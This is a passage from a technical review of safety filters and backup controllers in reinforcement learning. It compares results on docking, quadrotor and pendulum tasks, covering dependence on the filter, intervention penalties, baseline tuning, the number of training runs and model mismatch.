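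The table shows results for PPO on the two-dimensional docking task. Both types of assurance switch to a backup controller. One decides when to switch by simulating the backup controller's path, and the other by checking whether the craft is about to leave a predefined safe set.

| Assurance in training | Penalty | Docked, assurance on | Docked, assurance off | Violations per run, assurance off |
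|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated path | no | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Simulated path | yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Predefined safe set | no | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Predefined safe set | yes | 88% | 89% | 1 |

The policies in the first two rows depended on the assurance. Those in the third row docked about as often without it, but they were unsafe in both conditions. Their average return with the assurance on was −22.5, and only the deduction of at least 0.1 for every step above the speed limit could make it that low. Hamilton and colleagues' tables report interventions when the assurance is on and violations when it is off, so this failure shows up only in the return. Logging both counts in every test would have made the failure easy to see.

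The size of the penalty may also explain why it removed the violations for one type of assurance and not the other. The penalty for each intervention was only 0.001. With the simulated-path assurance, about 140 interventions in a run added up to a penalty of about 0.14, compared with a reward of 1 for docking, so training put little pressure on the policy to stop relying on the assurance. With the predefined safe set, the learner could still exceed the speed limit, so it probably also received the speeding penalty of at least 0.1 a step.

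Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig measured it in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), using a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. A predictive filter enforced position limits 5% tighter than the figure-eight, so a quadrotor that followed the path perfectly would break them. When the filter was used in training, the learner was also penalised for corrections and started each episode in a state the filter had certified as safe. The researchers trained five policies with PPO at each setting and tested them from 100 starting states. The highest possible return was 250.

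| Training | Penalty weight | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter | 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Without filter | 0.1, for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| With filter | 0.1, for corrections | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| With filter | 1, for corrections | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| With filter | 10, for corrections | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| With filter | 100, for corrections | 202.4 | 202.3 |

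At weights of 0.1 and 1, the policies were useless without their filter. At 10, the average return was the same with and without it, and the policies scored only 3.4 points lower than at the best weight. At 100, they scored another 8 points lower. Equal returns did not make the policies safe, since all of them still broke some limits when the filter was off. SAILR, which ends an episode at each intervention, also produced unsafe policies on one task when its intervention rule was too simple.

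The policies trained without the filter scored 222 by leaving the permitted area. When run with the filter on, they scored lower than the best policies trained with it, so this filter does not seem to have harmed learning. It also reduced the share of training steps with a violation from 83% to 0.2%.

Training with the filter passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps, but each step took five times as long to compute, so it needed about twice the computing time. Saving steps would matter more on a real quadrotor, where each step takes a fixed time and crashes are expensive.

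### Comparing replacement, projection and masking

Using the same safe set, Krasowski and colleagues compared three kinds of safety measure: projection, masking, and replacement by a random safe action. They tested these on a pendulum and on a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with ten runs for each of five algorithms.

All three measures prevented every violation. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened much less often than projection. Adding a fixed penalty for interventions improved both methods, which then outperformed the average of the unprotected learners. Hamilton and colleagues also found that switching to a backup controller generally produced better final policies than making the smallest possible correction.

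A small correction can interfere more with learning than a large one. Krasowski and colleagues observed that projection, which changes an unsafe action as little as possible, often leaves the machine near the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain at the next step. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones also gives the learner more varied data.

These results do not contradict those of Cao and colleagues, who saw learning stall with a hard switch and a backup controller whose target differed from the task's. Both of Krasowski and colleagues' tasks were to hold the machine at a rest point, and a cautious controller is less likely to interfere with that.

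The benchmark also tested which action the learner should record. Recording the executed action helped when the safety layer projected actions but hurt when it replaced them, particularly for PPO. PPO is designed to learn from data collected by its current policy, and a replacement action may be one that the policy would almost never choose. Hamilton and colleagues saw a similar effect on the pendulum. When executed actions were recorded, PPO's score fell from 988 to 851 with the assurance on, and to 307 with it off. SAC, which can learn from other policies' actions, still scored 985.

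The results for masking are harder to interpret. Krasowski and colleagues' version for continuous actions requires the permitted actions to form a box around the centre of the action range, so it may exclude many safe actions. Its intervention rate measures the size of the permitted set rather than the number of corrections, so it can't be compared with the rates for the other two methods.

### Unequal tuning and too few runs

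Unequal training conditions can make a safety measure look better than it is. Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier studies and found that some gave easier starting states or better-tuned settings only to the protected learner. Others made the unprotected learner continue after a crash and learn to recover from it. When they removed these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

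The quadrotor study shows how much tuning the baseline matters. Unfiltered policies trained without a violation penalty scored 13.9 points less than the best filtered ones. Choosing the best of four penalties reduced the gap to 3.8 points. Some of the remaining gap may come from the safe starting states, which only the filtered learners had in this comparison. In a separate test, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that these starting states significantly improved learning.

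The ablation by Hamilton and colleagues has a similar weakness. The unprotected learner lost at least 0.1 for each step above the speed limit, 100 times the penalty for an intervention. This difference may have contributed to their finding that penalties matter more than safe exploration. They also trained SAC with docking rewards designed for PPO. SAC rarely docked with or without assurance, so those runs provide little evidence about how assurance affects it.

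Differences between training runs can be as large as the effect of the measure. Hamilton and colleagues trained four groups of ten policies on the two-dimensional docking task, using the penalised learner without assurance. When tested without assurance, the groups docked in 68%, 69%, 76% and 93% of their runs, although the setup appears to have been the same. The difference between 73% and 91% for some of their training methods could therefore be due to chance.

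Suppose the returns of separate training runs have a standard deviation of s and roughly follow a normal distribution. At the usual 5% significance level, the difference between two averages has to exceed about

2.3s with three runs each
1.5s with five runs each
0.9s with ten runs each

In the illustrative table, a standard deviation of 20 would give a threshold of about 30 for five runs each, well below the final gap of 95. With three runs, Zhang and colleagues found a drop of 10.2 on the car-circling task when the policy trained without its filter, only slightly above the threshold of about 8.4. Testing each policy many times does not make up for having few training runs, because 1,000 tests of ten policies still cover only ten runs.

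### When the simulated safety model is too good

In simulation, the filter often has an almost perfect model of the machine. In experiments by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, the model's largest one-step prediction error was 0.0205 for a simulated quadrotor and 0.1267 for a real one, for which they used a simpler model. These figures are only roughly comparable because the two models use different variables and time steps.

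The real data contained many outliers, so they designed the filter for an error of 0.0515, the mean plus three standard deviations. This is less than half the largest error measured, so the filter's theoretical guarantee did not cover every error the quadrotor might encounter. They also let the filter exceed its limits slightly when it could not find a solution.

Each policy was flown five times with the filter on. The best policy trained with the filter scored 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for a policy trained with neither the filter nor a penalty, and 312 for one trained with only the penalty. The 52-point lead over the first was mostly due to the weakness of that baseline. These flights did not measure dependence on the filter, because no policy was also flown with it off.

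A designer can test for this problem in simulation by making the filter's model wrong on purpose. The simulated machine could carry extra weight, respond late or have noisy sensors while the filter keeps its original assumptions. The designer then repeats the tests with the filter on and off. If violations appear with the filter on, its model needs a larger safety margin. If no violations appear but the filter corrects the policy much more often, the policy may need training under the same errors.

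Yang and colleagues trained policies with random velocity errors whose standard deviation was 20% of the maximum speed. With the filter off, success fell from 92.7% to 91.7% for the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty, and from 91.9% to 87.6% for the policy trained with the penalty alone. Training with a filter may therefore help more when the machine is unpredictable, although they did not report how much results varied between training runs.

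Switching the filter off may be too dangerous on real hardware, but the designer can still measure how often and how strongly it corrects the policy, and compare these figures with those from simulation. If either is much higher on hardware, this suggests that the simulated tests no longer represent the machine.
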